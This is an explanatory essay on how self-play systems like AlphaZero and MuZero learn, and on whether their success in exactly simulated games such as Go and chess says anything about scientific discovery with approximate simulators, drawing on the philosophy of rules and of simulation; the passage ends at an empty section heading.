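# When the simulator is the world and when it only approximates it: what self-play success implies for scientific discovery

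## Self-play, simulators and the question they raise

In self-play, a computer program produces its own training data by playing against copies of itself or by setting problems for them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a backgammon program by self-play until it reached the level of human experts.

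Self-play became widely known through a series of programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned from records of human games, about 160,000 of them according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, trained only on games against itself, and then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

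The programs surpassed what people had learned about these games over centuries, with moves such as the 37th in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Players of every level have since studied that move. Many researchers hope for something similar in the sciences. Understanding the basis for that hope requires a few terms and a fairly exact picture of how AlphaZero learned.

### The parts of a self-play system

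Go can illustrate all the terms. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and often a score. In Go, the state is the position on the board and the action is a move. The simulator places the new stone, removes any captured stones, and returns the resulting position. When the game is over, it scores the game and returns the result.

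The agent is whatever chooses the moves, and its policy is how likely it is to play each available move in any position. A beginner's policy might be to capture something whenever possible. A reward is a number the agent receives for the outcome, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. In Go, AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing during the game, so capturing twenty stones earned nothing unless the player went on to win.

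The reward is based on a success criterion, the condition that the agent has to meet. In Go, the criterion is winning under the scoring rules. A verifier is the procedure that determines whether an output meets the criterion. In Go, this is a count of the points at the end of the game. For a mathematical proof, the verifier can be a proof-checking program, and for software it can be a suite of tests.

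Finally, search means trying out many possible actions in the simulator before choosing one. Human players do this in their heads when they think "if I go there, she goes there". Go has far too many possible games to search them all, so a good search needs a way to choose which moves to consider and a way to judge a position without playing it out. AlphaZero used a neural network for both.

### The AlphaZero training loop

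Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account of the procedure in *Science* in December 2018. Their paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describes a cycle that starts from a network with random parameters.

The network takes a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, *p*, with one entry for every move, and a number, *v*, which estimates how the game will end on the scale from −1 to +1. The list *p* is the raw policy. In a game without draws, *v* can be converted directly to the chance of winning, so 0 means 50% and 0.5 means 75%. Neither output is useful before training.

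Tree search then improves on the proposal. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves it has seldom tried, moves the network gives a high probability, and moves that have led to good values so far. When a continuation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for every move that led there. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another only 5%, but the first lets the opponent capture a large group three moves later. As the search uncovers this, the move's average value drops and later simulations turn to other moves. After all 800 simulations, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, *π*. This is usually a better policy than *p* because it includes the results of looking ahead.

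The program picks each move according to *π*, with some random noise so that the games vary. It plays both sides this way until the game ends. The simulator then applies the scoring rules to the final position and returns the outcome, *z*.

Training uses positions from these games. For each one the program has what the network predicted (*p* and *v*), what the search preferred (*π*) and what in the end happened (*z*). It adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce this quantity:

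*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The squared term grows with the gap between the predicted and actual results. The term with the logarithm is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The last term keeps the parameters small, a common way to avoid fitting the data too closely. The network therefore learns to guess, without searching, what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from this better guess and can spend its simulations on more promising lines. The updated network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

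Self-play makes the program stronger, rather than leading it in circles, for two reasons. First, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Plaat describes self-play as a curriculum that orders itself from easy to hard. Early games are between two novices, and the problems get harder only as fast as the player improves. Any trick that works is immediately available to the other side too, so the program has to learn to counter it. Second, every game ends in a result, *z*, that does not depend on anyone's judgement. The network's judgements are guesses, and for a long time bad ones, but each round of training pulls them towards these results.

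Training was large in scale for its time, running for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. Nearly all of the hardware went into generating games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors for this and 16 newer-generation ones to train the network on those games.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to overtake a reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | about 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
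| Shogi | 24 million | about 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 140 million | about 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |

Lower figures than those in the table's row for Go are still in circulation. They come from a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, which reported 21 million games and 34 hours. Yamashita (2019) compared the preprint with the 2018 version in a post to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, and found 140 million games and 13 days in the later version, with the chess and shogi figures unchanged. By the later figures, the system finished about 125 games of Go every second. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000.

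The trained program won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, winning 155 and losing 6. Repeating such results soon took less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which learns by the same kind of loop with about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. In 19 days, on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it surpassed the final version of an earlier replication that had used thousands of them for two weeks.

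### What AlphaZero had from the start

AlphaZero was given the rules of the games it played, though accounts of it tend to emphasise that it had no human games, opening book or advice from masters. The preprint lists "perfect knowledge of the game rules" among the domain knowledge that went into the program. The search used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, discusses the same feature as a robotics researcher. Before AlphaZero commits to a move, it has access to the exact board that would follow and the board after each possible reply. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such exact predictions. Stein notes that programs that tried to predict the next frames of a video had trouble looking more than a few frames ahead.

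DeepMind later relaxed this condition in part. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its program MuZero works without predefined game rules. MuZero searches in a model learned from experience, but the games that supplied that experience were still played and scored under the real rules.

AlphaZero could also try any move with only a little computing. In Go, it ran the 800 simulations for each training move in a fifth of a second. A disastrous line of play only lowered an average in the search tree, and the program could return to the same position and try something else any number of times. A chemist who wanted to try 800 variants of every step in a synthesis would need materials, equipment and a great deal of time, and could not go back a step once the sample had spoiled.

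### The question

Bugs aside, the Go program's simulator could not be wrong about Go, because there is no separate game outside the program that its results could fail to match. If it returns a position in which White's group is off the board, White has lost the group.

A chemistry simulator can be wrong about chemistry. Its target, the system its results are meant to describe, is actual molecules, which behave as they do whatever the program returns. The difference between what the simulator predicts and what the target does is its model error, and the only way to find out how large that error is in a given case is validation, which means checking the predictions against observations. Protein folding is one example. Quanta Magazine describes Foldit, an online game in which players fold a protein on the screen and receive points for how stable and feasible the structure is, and suggests that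 a machine might train itself by trying to beat its own best score. A machine might well improve its score this way, but the points come from a formula that only approximates the physics, so a fold with a record score may not be the one the protein takes up in a cell.

Does success where the simulator is the world give reason to expect discoveries where it only approximates the world? In *AlphaZero*, the DeepMind post that accompanied the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote that the program's creative insights, together with encouraging results from other projects, gave them confidence that general learning systems would one day help solve important scientific problems. Others had already voiced doubts. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all such results had come in "settings where you can perfectly simulate the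 world". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, distinguished sharply between a true, perfect model of an environment and one that a program has estimated from data.

Doubts from 2018 deserve some suspicion, because many predictions about AI from that period have failed. The same article called the video game StarCraft II beyond the reach of machines, and Plaat already counts StarCraft among the breakthroughs of self-play. That failed prediction doesn't weaken Finn's point, because StarCraft is hard for its hidden information and enormous number of possible actions, and the software still defines the game completely.

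The inference from Go to science has two versions, which need different evidence. According to the first, success in Go came from a method in which search and learning improve each other, given a simulator, a success criterion and enough computing power. The same method applied to a simulator of molecules should therefore produce findings about molecules. AlphaZero lends this some support, since DeepMind used the same algorithm and network architecture, with hardly any adjustment, for three quite different games. However, all three games had exact rules, so the experiment did not test whether the method works when the simulator is only approximate. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has named three criteria for problems that suit the approach, one of which is plentiful data or an accurate simulator.

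The other version is that an agent trained for long enough on problems with a dependable verifier, such as proofs and programs, becomes better at reasoning in general. It would learn, for example, to break a problem into parts or abandon an approach that isn't working, and it could apply these skills to questions about molecules even if chemistry had no good simulator. AlphaZero is no evidence for this, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not take a Go position as input. Any support has to come from systems that use a single set of parameters across many subjects, as large language models do.

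Either version could be true without the other. A program with no general skill might find a useful compound by searching a simulator that is accurate enough. A laboratory with no simulator worth searching might still gain a lot from a better reasoner.

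## What makes a simulator the world rather than a model of it

A Go program and a weather program both run a simulator, but they differ in what, if anything, could show that the simulator's output is wrong. Philosophers developed most of the ideas needed to describe this difference while discussing baseball, football and chess.

### Rules that create an activity

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, described practices as activities that their own rules make possible, in order to separate justifying a practice from justifying a single act within it. The rules come logically before the acts. Without the rules of baseball, people could still swing sticks and run across fields, but nobody could strike out or steal a base. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a batter who asks for a fourth strike. The most charitable reading is that the batter wants to know what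 the rules are, because the rules of baseball already settle the request.

John Searle, another American philosopher, made a similar distinction well known in the 1960s. Some rules regulate behaviour that already exists, as etiquette regulates how people treat each other. Other rules create the behaviour, as the rules of football make it possible to play football. A driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving, but a player who moves a rook diagonally has not made a chess move. Lorini and Żełaniec, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, note that Searle's distinction closely resembles an older one by the philosopher Znamierowski, between imperative norms and construction norms.

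The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that the distinction is between descriptions of acts, not kinds of rule. The same hand movement can be described as "sliding a piece of wood two squares" or as "castling", and only the second description depends on the rules of chess. This correction is useful for simulators because a program can be exact about an event under one description and useless under another. A chess program, for example, represents castling exactly but does not model how the wood slides.

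A simulator of an activity also isn't exact just because rules create the activity. Football is Searle's example of an activity created by rules, and a football video game is plainly a model. The rules create goals and offsides, but they don't determine where the ball goes when a wet boot hits it. That depends on leather, muscle and air, whose behavior the programmers can only approximate.

### The same game in any material

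Chess, unlike football, is also digital. Haugeland (1985), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described formal systems as games in which players move, alter, add or remove tokens, such as chessmen or Go stones. These games are digital, meaning that players can reliably produce and recognise each type of token from a fixed list. A knight a few millimetres off the centre of its square is still completely on that square, whereas in football a few millimetres can decide whether the ball has crossed the line.

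Chess is therefore the same game whether it is played with wooden or ivory pieces, by postcard, or in a computer's memory. Two people who play by post, each with a board at home, are playing one game. A position stored in a program as a list of numbers is a chess position in the same sense as one written on a postcard.

This is why Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet doesn't apply to chess. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* while arguing that running the right program is not enough to have a mind. Rain wets people because it is water, and the program contains no water. Chess doesn't depend on any such material, so a person checkmated by a program on a screen has lost a game of chess.

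AlphaZero's 44 million training games can reveal facts about chess even if a computer has no intentions and so cannot really play. *Constitutive Rules and Agency*, a book chapter that contrasts its account with Searle's, argues that the rules of chess define a pattern of activity that can occur unintentionally, and that following the rules means producing the pattern on purpose. AlphaZero may not follow the rules in that full sense, but its games still fit the pattern, and what they reveal about chess depends only on the pattern.

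The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied the contrast to machine learning in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI in late December 2023. He wrote that a computer that wins at chess or Go wins the real game, even though its board is digital, while a computer that does well at driving a simulated car or designing a simulated rocket has solved a different and probably much easier problem. The problem is different because a simulated car is only a model of a car, but it need not be easier, since a programmer can make a simulated road more crowded or more slippery than most real ones.

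A domain is rule-defined if rules create its states and actions and alone determine what follows from each action, regardless of what physically represents the states. A simulator that implements those rules correctly cannot be wrong about the domain, even when the rules involve chance. The rules of backgammon, for example, assume fair dice, so a simulator can use the exact odds. Using a loaded die is cheating, so the results wouldn't show that the simulator is wrong.

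A modelled domain exists whether or not anyone writes a simulator for it, and the simulator represents it with some error, however small. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss divide reasoning about such a domain into two steps. The scientist first establishes a conclusion about a stand-in, which they call the proximate system, and then exports that conclusion to the target. They don't think these steps are specific to computer simulation. Researchers also take them when they experiment on mice to find out whether smoking causes cancer in humans, or test a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel. In each case the stand-in and the target are different types of thing, so the export needs its own justification. A chess program doesn't require this second step, because conclusions about the game it simulates are already conclusions about chess.

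### What would count as the simulator being wrong

Observation can show that even a very accurate model of the physical world is wrong. Astronomers predict solar eclipses years ahead to within seconds, but if an eclipse began ten minutes late, and the clocks and the code were in order, they would have to correct their model. No event at a tournament could require such a correction to a chess program that implements the rules correctly. If a player castles illegally and nobody notices, the arbiter has missed an illegal move. If the International Chess Federation changes the castling rule, the program still correctly simulates chess under the old rules.

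*Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes several of the many sources of error in a storm simulator. Physicists treat the air as a continuous fluid and write equations for it. To run these on a computer, programmers divide space and time into small steps, so the program only approximates the solution of the original equations. Some processes are too small for the grid, and programmers replace them with a simpler formula whose parameters may not correspond to anything physical. Even the choice of compiler, the software that translates code for a particular machine, can change the results. Even if all these choices are good, the output still differs from what happens in a real storm.

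Chess programs also contain mistakes, but of a different kind. Suppose a programmer forgets the rule that a king may not castle through an attacked square. An agent trained by self-play on this program would learn to escape danger with the illegal move and might become superhumanly good at the program's version of the game. Its discoveries would be true of that version, but some of them would be false of chess.

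Programmers can find the bug by checking the code against the rules of chess, without observing nature. They have the program count every legal sequence of moves up to some length, then compare the totals with published ones. From the starting position there are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three. Castling can't occur before White's fourth move, so programmers also count from positions where it is immediately available. A wrong total proves that the program has a bug.

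### Three parts to judge separately

A self-play system depends on how states change, what counts as success, and whether the question it answers is the one people care about. Any of these can be exact while another is not, so calling the whole system exact or approximate is too coarse. For example, a proof checker can correctly verify that a proof follows from the axioms even though the statement it checks is not the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Similarly, a program can pass every test in a suite and still not do what its users need.

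| Case | How states change | What counts as success | Is it the question people care about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chess program, asked for the best move | Exact | Exact | Yes, for analysing positions |
| Chess program with a castling bug | Exact for another game | Exact | No |
| Go program using a different scoring rule from the tournament | Exact | Exact for another rule set | Nearly |
| Conway's Game of Life | Exact | Nothing, until someone adds a goal | Depends on the purpose |
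| Tournament chess with clocks and tired players | Approximate | Exact | Only with a model of the players |
| MuZero's learned model of chess | Approximate | Approximate in the model, exact in the real game | Yes |
| Simulated driving | Approximate | Approximate | In part |

Go players use several rule sets. Chinese rules count a player's stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Japanese rules count the surrounded points and the prisoners but not the stones. Near the end of a game, placing an unnecessary stone inside one's own territory loses a point under Japanese rules and usually nothing under Chinese rules. An agent trained only with Chinese scoring has no reason to avoid such moves, and could turn a half-point win into a loss at a Japanese tournament. The two rule sets define slightly different games, so neither is a mistaken theory of Go. A simulator can implement either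 one exactly, as long as the programmer chooses the right one. Wu avoided the choice for KataGo by randomly varying some of the rules during training, so that one network learned a family of games.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, has rules but no players. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next generation. A program can run these rules without error. However, Conway's grid is infinite and a computer's memory is finite, so a simple implementation will depart from the rules once a pattern reaches the edge of the stored grid.

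Conway's Game of Life has no winning condition, so anyone who wants to train an agent on it has to add one, such as finding the ten-cell pattern that takes longest to settle down. This goal can be defined as exactly as checkmate. But if someone uses Life to study how bacteria spread, the same code becomes a model, and a poor one.

Tournament chess shows how a rule-defined game can become part of a domain that has to be modelled. Suppose a player in the fifth hour of a game has thirty seconds left. An analysis program recommends a sacrifice that wins if the player finds the next eleven moves without a mistake. A duller move keeps a small advantage and is hard to spoil. The program may be completely right about the position, but the player needs to know which move gives a tired person the best chance against this opponent in thirty seconds, and the rules of chess don't determine that. The tournament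 rules set the clock, but they don't determine how long a person takes to find a move. A simulator of this situation would need a model of fatigue and nerves, and that model could be wrong.

MuZero plays games defined by exact rules, but the simulator it uses for search is approximate. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules* describes how the program tries actions and learns which ones the rules allow and which bring rewards. MuZero models only what matters for its decisions. DeepMind illustrated this by saying that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

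MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current position on the board. Deeper in its search tree it relies on a learned model, so the search can include illegal moves or continue past checkmate. The model can therefore be wrong about chess, just as a weather model can be wrong about the weather.

MuZero could play an unlimited number of quick, real games, which kept these errors in check. A mistake that affected its play sooner or later led to a result that contradicted it. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program still played Ms. Pac-Man well when DeepMind limited it to six or seven simulations per move, too few to cover all the available actions. MuZero is good evidence that search can work with an approximate model, but we can infer much less from it about domains where each real outcome takes a week in a laboratory, because MuZero always had the real game to correct its model.

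### The objection that physics is also a set of rules

In November 2023 Lee argued that computer chess is a poor guide to other tasks because programs can't look ahead with the same certainty in the real world. Isaac King, a reader of Understanding AI, called this a category error. He wrote that the world also follows "relatively simple deterministic rules", namely physics, and that each "move" in it leads to a known outcome. The world has far more possibilities than chess, but chess already has too many to search completely. With about 35 options per move, ten alternating moves give almost three quadrillion sequences. Programs managed by learning which sequences to ignore. King saw no sharp line between such games and the rest of life, including geopolitics.

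The objection uses "rules" in two senses, though it does work against anyone who thinks games are special because they are small. The rules of chess create chess, while the laws that physicists write down describe something that was there before them. If a player moves a bishop like a knight, the move is illegal and the rule stands. But when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted, the error was in the theory, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the difference. Even if a program happened to contain the true laws of physics, we would still have to test it against observations, because there is no rulebook to compare it with.

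King could answer that this point is about what people know, not about the world. Perhaps nature has final laws, as definite as Conway's, and a program that ran them would be exact. To run that program, someone would need to know the laws and the starting conditions and have a computer that could do the calculation.

In much of engineering, unknown laws are the least serious of these difficulties. King pointed out that engineers can put up skyscrapers of new designs without first watching prototypes collapse, because their models of steel, concrete and wind are good. This is a fair argument that a model can be accurate enough to rely on, but it doesn't make the model exact, since a collapse would still be evidence against it. The argument is also weaker where people are involved. Replying to a critic, a commenter who appears to be King grants that human beings are many layers of abstraction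 above the basic rules. Knowing those rules excludes a few things, such as perpetual motion, but human society is too complex for anyone to work out from them. The commenter still maintains that the real world is only more complicated than a game, not fundamentally different.

The starting conditions are harder. A chess player can see the whole position, but the AI that Lee imagined in his reply to King in Understanding AI, which plans an invasion of Taiwan, would need to know where the troops are, which weapons the other side has kept secret, how good morale is and whether the American public would support intervention. It could not deduce any of this from first principles. King had already argued that hidden information changes little, because a planner can assign probabilities to what it can't see. This works in a card game because the probabilities follow from the rules. If a poker player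 holds two cards from a full deck, an opponent has one of 1,225 equally likely pairs. An invasion planner has no such rules for working out which weapons a rival state may have hidden or how likely each one is.

Uncertainty about the starting state can also be a problem when no one is hiding information. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow as a forecast runs forward. If the error doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would allow equally accurate forecasts only ten days further ahead.

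King is right that the size of the tree isn't decisive, but he leaves out how much computation a single step takes. A chess program works out the position after a move exactly and with very little computation, however many other positions exist. Nobody can simulate even one moment of a rocket launch atom by atom. As Lee argued, engineers have to leave things out, and choosing what to leave out requires knowing how rockets fail, for example when fuel sloshing in a tank pushes the rocket off course. Learning which branches to ignore doesn't correct the errors that these omissions cause in the remaining branches.

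The Game of Life gives some idea of how much space and time an exact simulation can take, even when the laws are known perfectly. In 2006 Brice Due built a pattern in Life that behaves like a single Life cell. It fills a square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells, about four million in all, and takes 35,328 generations to compute one generation of that cell. Smaller or faster designs may be possible, but a computer built inside the world it simulates is at a large disadvantage.

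King also suggested a way around this problem: train a neural network on the results of physics and chemistry experiments until it can predict new ones. This resembles MuZero's approach, with nature in place of the game. The network might work very well, but it would still be a model, and only further experiments could reveal its errors. In a later comment in Understanding AI, a reader who appears to be King accepted that even a superintelligence would need external data for its simulations. The reader thought the remaining disagreement was about how much better than human simulations they could become. That depends on how large the model's errors are and how hard they are to reduce, which may differ a good deal between skyscrapers and wars.

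Lee's main example of a modelled domain, the driverless taxi company Waymo, needs updating. By 2021 Waymo's software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee thought this practice had not produced superhuman driving, partly because simulating a police officer who directs traffic would mean simulating the officer's brain. He was writing in the last days of 2023. His essay refers to crash figures he had covered "last week" in Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers*, and those figures come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which appeared on 20 December. At that point Waymo had data from 7.1 million miles without a driver, with three injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 13.

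Waymo now reports 170.7 million such miles through December 2025, about 24 times as many. Researchers outside the company also find a lower crash rate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, although they had to make laborious adjustments because companies and human drivers report crashes under different requirements. These records don't separate what the software learned in simulation from what it learned on the road. But they make driving a weak example for the claim that practice in an approximate simulator can't help a program do better than people. Lee's distinction between the real task and the simulated one still holds for Waymo. The simulated police officer is a programmer's guess about how officers behave, and the company can only learn how good the guess is from officers on real streets.

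## What counts as a discovery inside a simulator

For more than a century, most chess players believed that a king and two bishops could not normally beat a king and a knight. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had a computer work backwards from every checkmate with these pieces. He found that the bishops usually win, although it can take them 66 moves. The answer followed from the rules of chess, but nobody had worked it out, and Thompson did so without observing anything new about the world.

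An astronomer who finds another moon of Jupiter also makes a discovery, but the known laws of gravity are consistent with the moon existing or not, so someone had to look. The moon is an empirical discovery, a fact that the known rules leave open, while Thompson's result is a derived discovery, a consequence of known rules that nobody had worked out before.

Discoveries about chess positions are always derived from the rules, because the rules fix the outcome of every line of play. Chemistry has both derived and empirical discoveries, because a chemist can derive what a model implies but has to check whether real molecules behave that way.

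### New moves from old rules

A derived discovery can be as much of an achievement as any other, even though the rules already determine the answer, because people can know a set of rules perfectly and still not know nearly everything that follows from them. For example, anyone who can multiply knows all the rules that determine the prime factors of a 600-digit number, yet finding those factors may be beyond every computer in the world.

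Move 37 is the most famous example from self-play. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee Sedol's. Go teachers usually discourage this so early in the game because it helps the opponent take solid territory along the side. DeepMind estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

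Move 37 had been legal for as long as people had played Go, and its merits depended only on the rules. If the rules forbid repeating a position, Go is a finite game, so one side must win from any position if both play perfectly. But AlphaGo did not prove that Move 37 was the best move, or even that it kept a winning position. Thompson's computer had checked every possibility, while AlphaGo had looked at a tiny fraction of them and relied on a network's estimates for the rest. AlphaGo's victory is good evidence for the move, but Lee could have lost the game through a later mistake.

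Players can copy a surprising move without knowing what general idea, if any, lies behind it. Schut and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it with a task. The network turns each position into a list of numbers, and the researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. They used both the network and the search tree to look for directions that could explain the plans AlphaZero chose.

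The researchers then filtered the candidates. They kept a concept only if another AI agent that lacked it could learn it from examples. It also had to be new, which they judged by whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This second test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. There was some reason to expect new concepts, because AlphaZero's positions were more varied than human ones in a late layer of the network, spanning 8,269 independent dimensions compared with 7,857. The positions themselves were about equally varied, with 728 dimensions for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. The difference in the late layer suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but it doesn't show that the extra content is useful.

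Four grandmasters took part in the study. Three had Elo ratings between 2700 and 2800, a level only a few dozen players reach, and the fourth was rated between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

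| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages come from very few puzzles. The players gained five, three, two and one correct answers, which raised their combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The puzzles in the last round were different and may have been easier, and no comparison group attempted them without first seeing AlphaZero's lines. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured how well the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero. The scores may understate how well they learned to do so, because in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

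In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster immediately developed White's bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a more advanced square, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. Several moves later in one line, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Players already knew about provoking pawn moves, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the new element is the connection with the queen sacrifice. Although the grandmaster already knew the rules of chess, he found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for this concept, and two out of four in the last round.

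### Surprise and confoundment

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, gave an influential reason to rank results from models below results from experiments. In *Experiments versus models* (2005), she argued that models can surprise researchers, but only experiments can also confound them, by producing surprising results that their existing theory cannot explain.

Her main example is a series of classroom markets that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Chamberlin made each student a buyer or a seller and handed out cards with the highest price a buyer could pay or the lowest a seller could accept. He took these numbers from a model of supply and demand, so he knew the price and number of sales the theory predicted. The students then bargained freely. On average they traded at lower prices than predicted and made more sales, and Chamberlin came to doubt that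 markets even tend towards equilibrium. He could not have learned this if the rules had forced the students to trade at the predicted price.

An economist who builds a mathematical model sets the limits on what it can do, even if those limits are hard to see. In principle, the economist can explain any unexpected result by tracing it back to the model. Beisbart developed this into a logical argument about computer simulations in *Are computer simulations experiments?* (2017). The assumptions and starting values of a deterministic simulation entail its results.

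Beisbart illustrates this with the experiment of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, who in the 1880s looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. They found none. To simulate the experiment, a programmer would have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the Earth moves relative to the ether or that it doesn't. The output would follow from that assumption, so no number of runs could show that the assumption was false.

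Parke (2014) replied in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* that surprises of both kinds occur in simulations. One of her examples is Avida, a program in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they copied each new mutant into a test environment, measured its fitness there, and killed the original if the mutation was beneficial. The population kept adapting. Some mutants performed worse when they received the inputs used in the test environment, so they were not killed.

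The researchers had access to all of Avida's code, and the result still surprised them. As Parke points out, even a programmer who knows every rule of a simulation usually has to run it to find out what happens. But the explanation for the mutants' survival was inside the program, as Morgan's argument implies it must be. Avida is therefore better evidence that simulations can surprise us, which Morgan did not deny, than that she was wrong about where the explanation lies.

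Parke's argument is more convincing against the general ranking of experiments above simulations. She argues that chemists know enough about bonding to calculate how replacing one atom with another changes the bond angles in a familiar molecule. Measuring the angles would cost much more without telling them anything further. But she accepts that physical systems may be better places to uncover hidden mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals. When Barbara McClintock studied the mottled patterns of maize, she found that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Geneticists had believed that each gene had a fixed position, and a simulation of maize based on that belief would not have shown genes moving.

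*The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) adopts and extends a different objection from the philosopher Adrian Currie. For Currie, a surprise matters if it is productive, meaning that it upsets expectations in a way that makes researchers rethink their explanations. Simulations can produce such surprises too. In his example, investigators simulated how sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, walked, and an unexpected result led them to re-examine their explanations. Currie agrees with Morgan that surprises in simulations and experiments have different sources. An experiment brings ideas into contact with new observations, while a simulation fills in and tests ideas that researchers already have.

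French and Murphy point out that productive surprise doesn't require a computer. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one and dropping them together. If heavier bodies fall faster, as Aristotle held, the pair should fall faster than the heavy ball alone because it weighs more. But it should also fall more slowly, because the light ball holds the heavy one back. Galileo found this contradiction in Aristotle's theory without making any new observation.

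French and Murphy's other main example is Einstein's derivation of *E* = *mc*². The physicist Lise Meitner heard him present the result in 1909, and decades later she still remembered it as "overwhelmingly new and surprising". Wittgenstein thought that anyone who is surprised by a proof has not yet understood it. This might explain surprise at a proof too long to keep in mind, but Einstein's paper was three pages long. French and Murphy argue that whether such a result confounds someone depends on which theory they start from. Special relativity explains the equation, since Einstein derived it from that theory. Physicists who still thought in terms of the older theory of electromagnetism found it much harder to accommodate.

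This matters in rule-defined domains such as chess, where players have theories as well as rules. The rules define how the queen moves, but the advice not to trade her for a knight and a bishop is a theory about how to win, and it can be wrong. AlphaZero's sacrifice follows the rules and conflicts with the advice. Thompson's calculation likewise refuted a belief about bishops as thoroughly as any experiment could. Beisbart allows for such cases, noting that simulations can falsify purely mathematical theories. In a rule-defined domain, a simulator can therefore refute any false belief about a game except one about its rules.

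Morgan's claim holds in a modelled domain, but in a narrower form. A simulator alone cannot reveal that its assumptions are false of the target. A market simulator programmed so that everyone accepts the equilibrium price could run a billion markets without producing Chamberlin's result. A simulation can still help researchers find an error by making a prediction that conflicts with what they already know. Beisbart describes a cosmologist who simulates galaxy formation, sees that the result doesn't look like the actual universe, and changes the initial distribution of matter. She needs the simulation to work out what her assumptions imply, but the evidence against them comes from observing the universe.

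### What an agent can miss in an exact simulator

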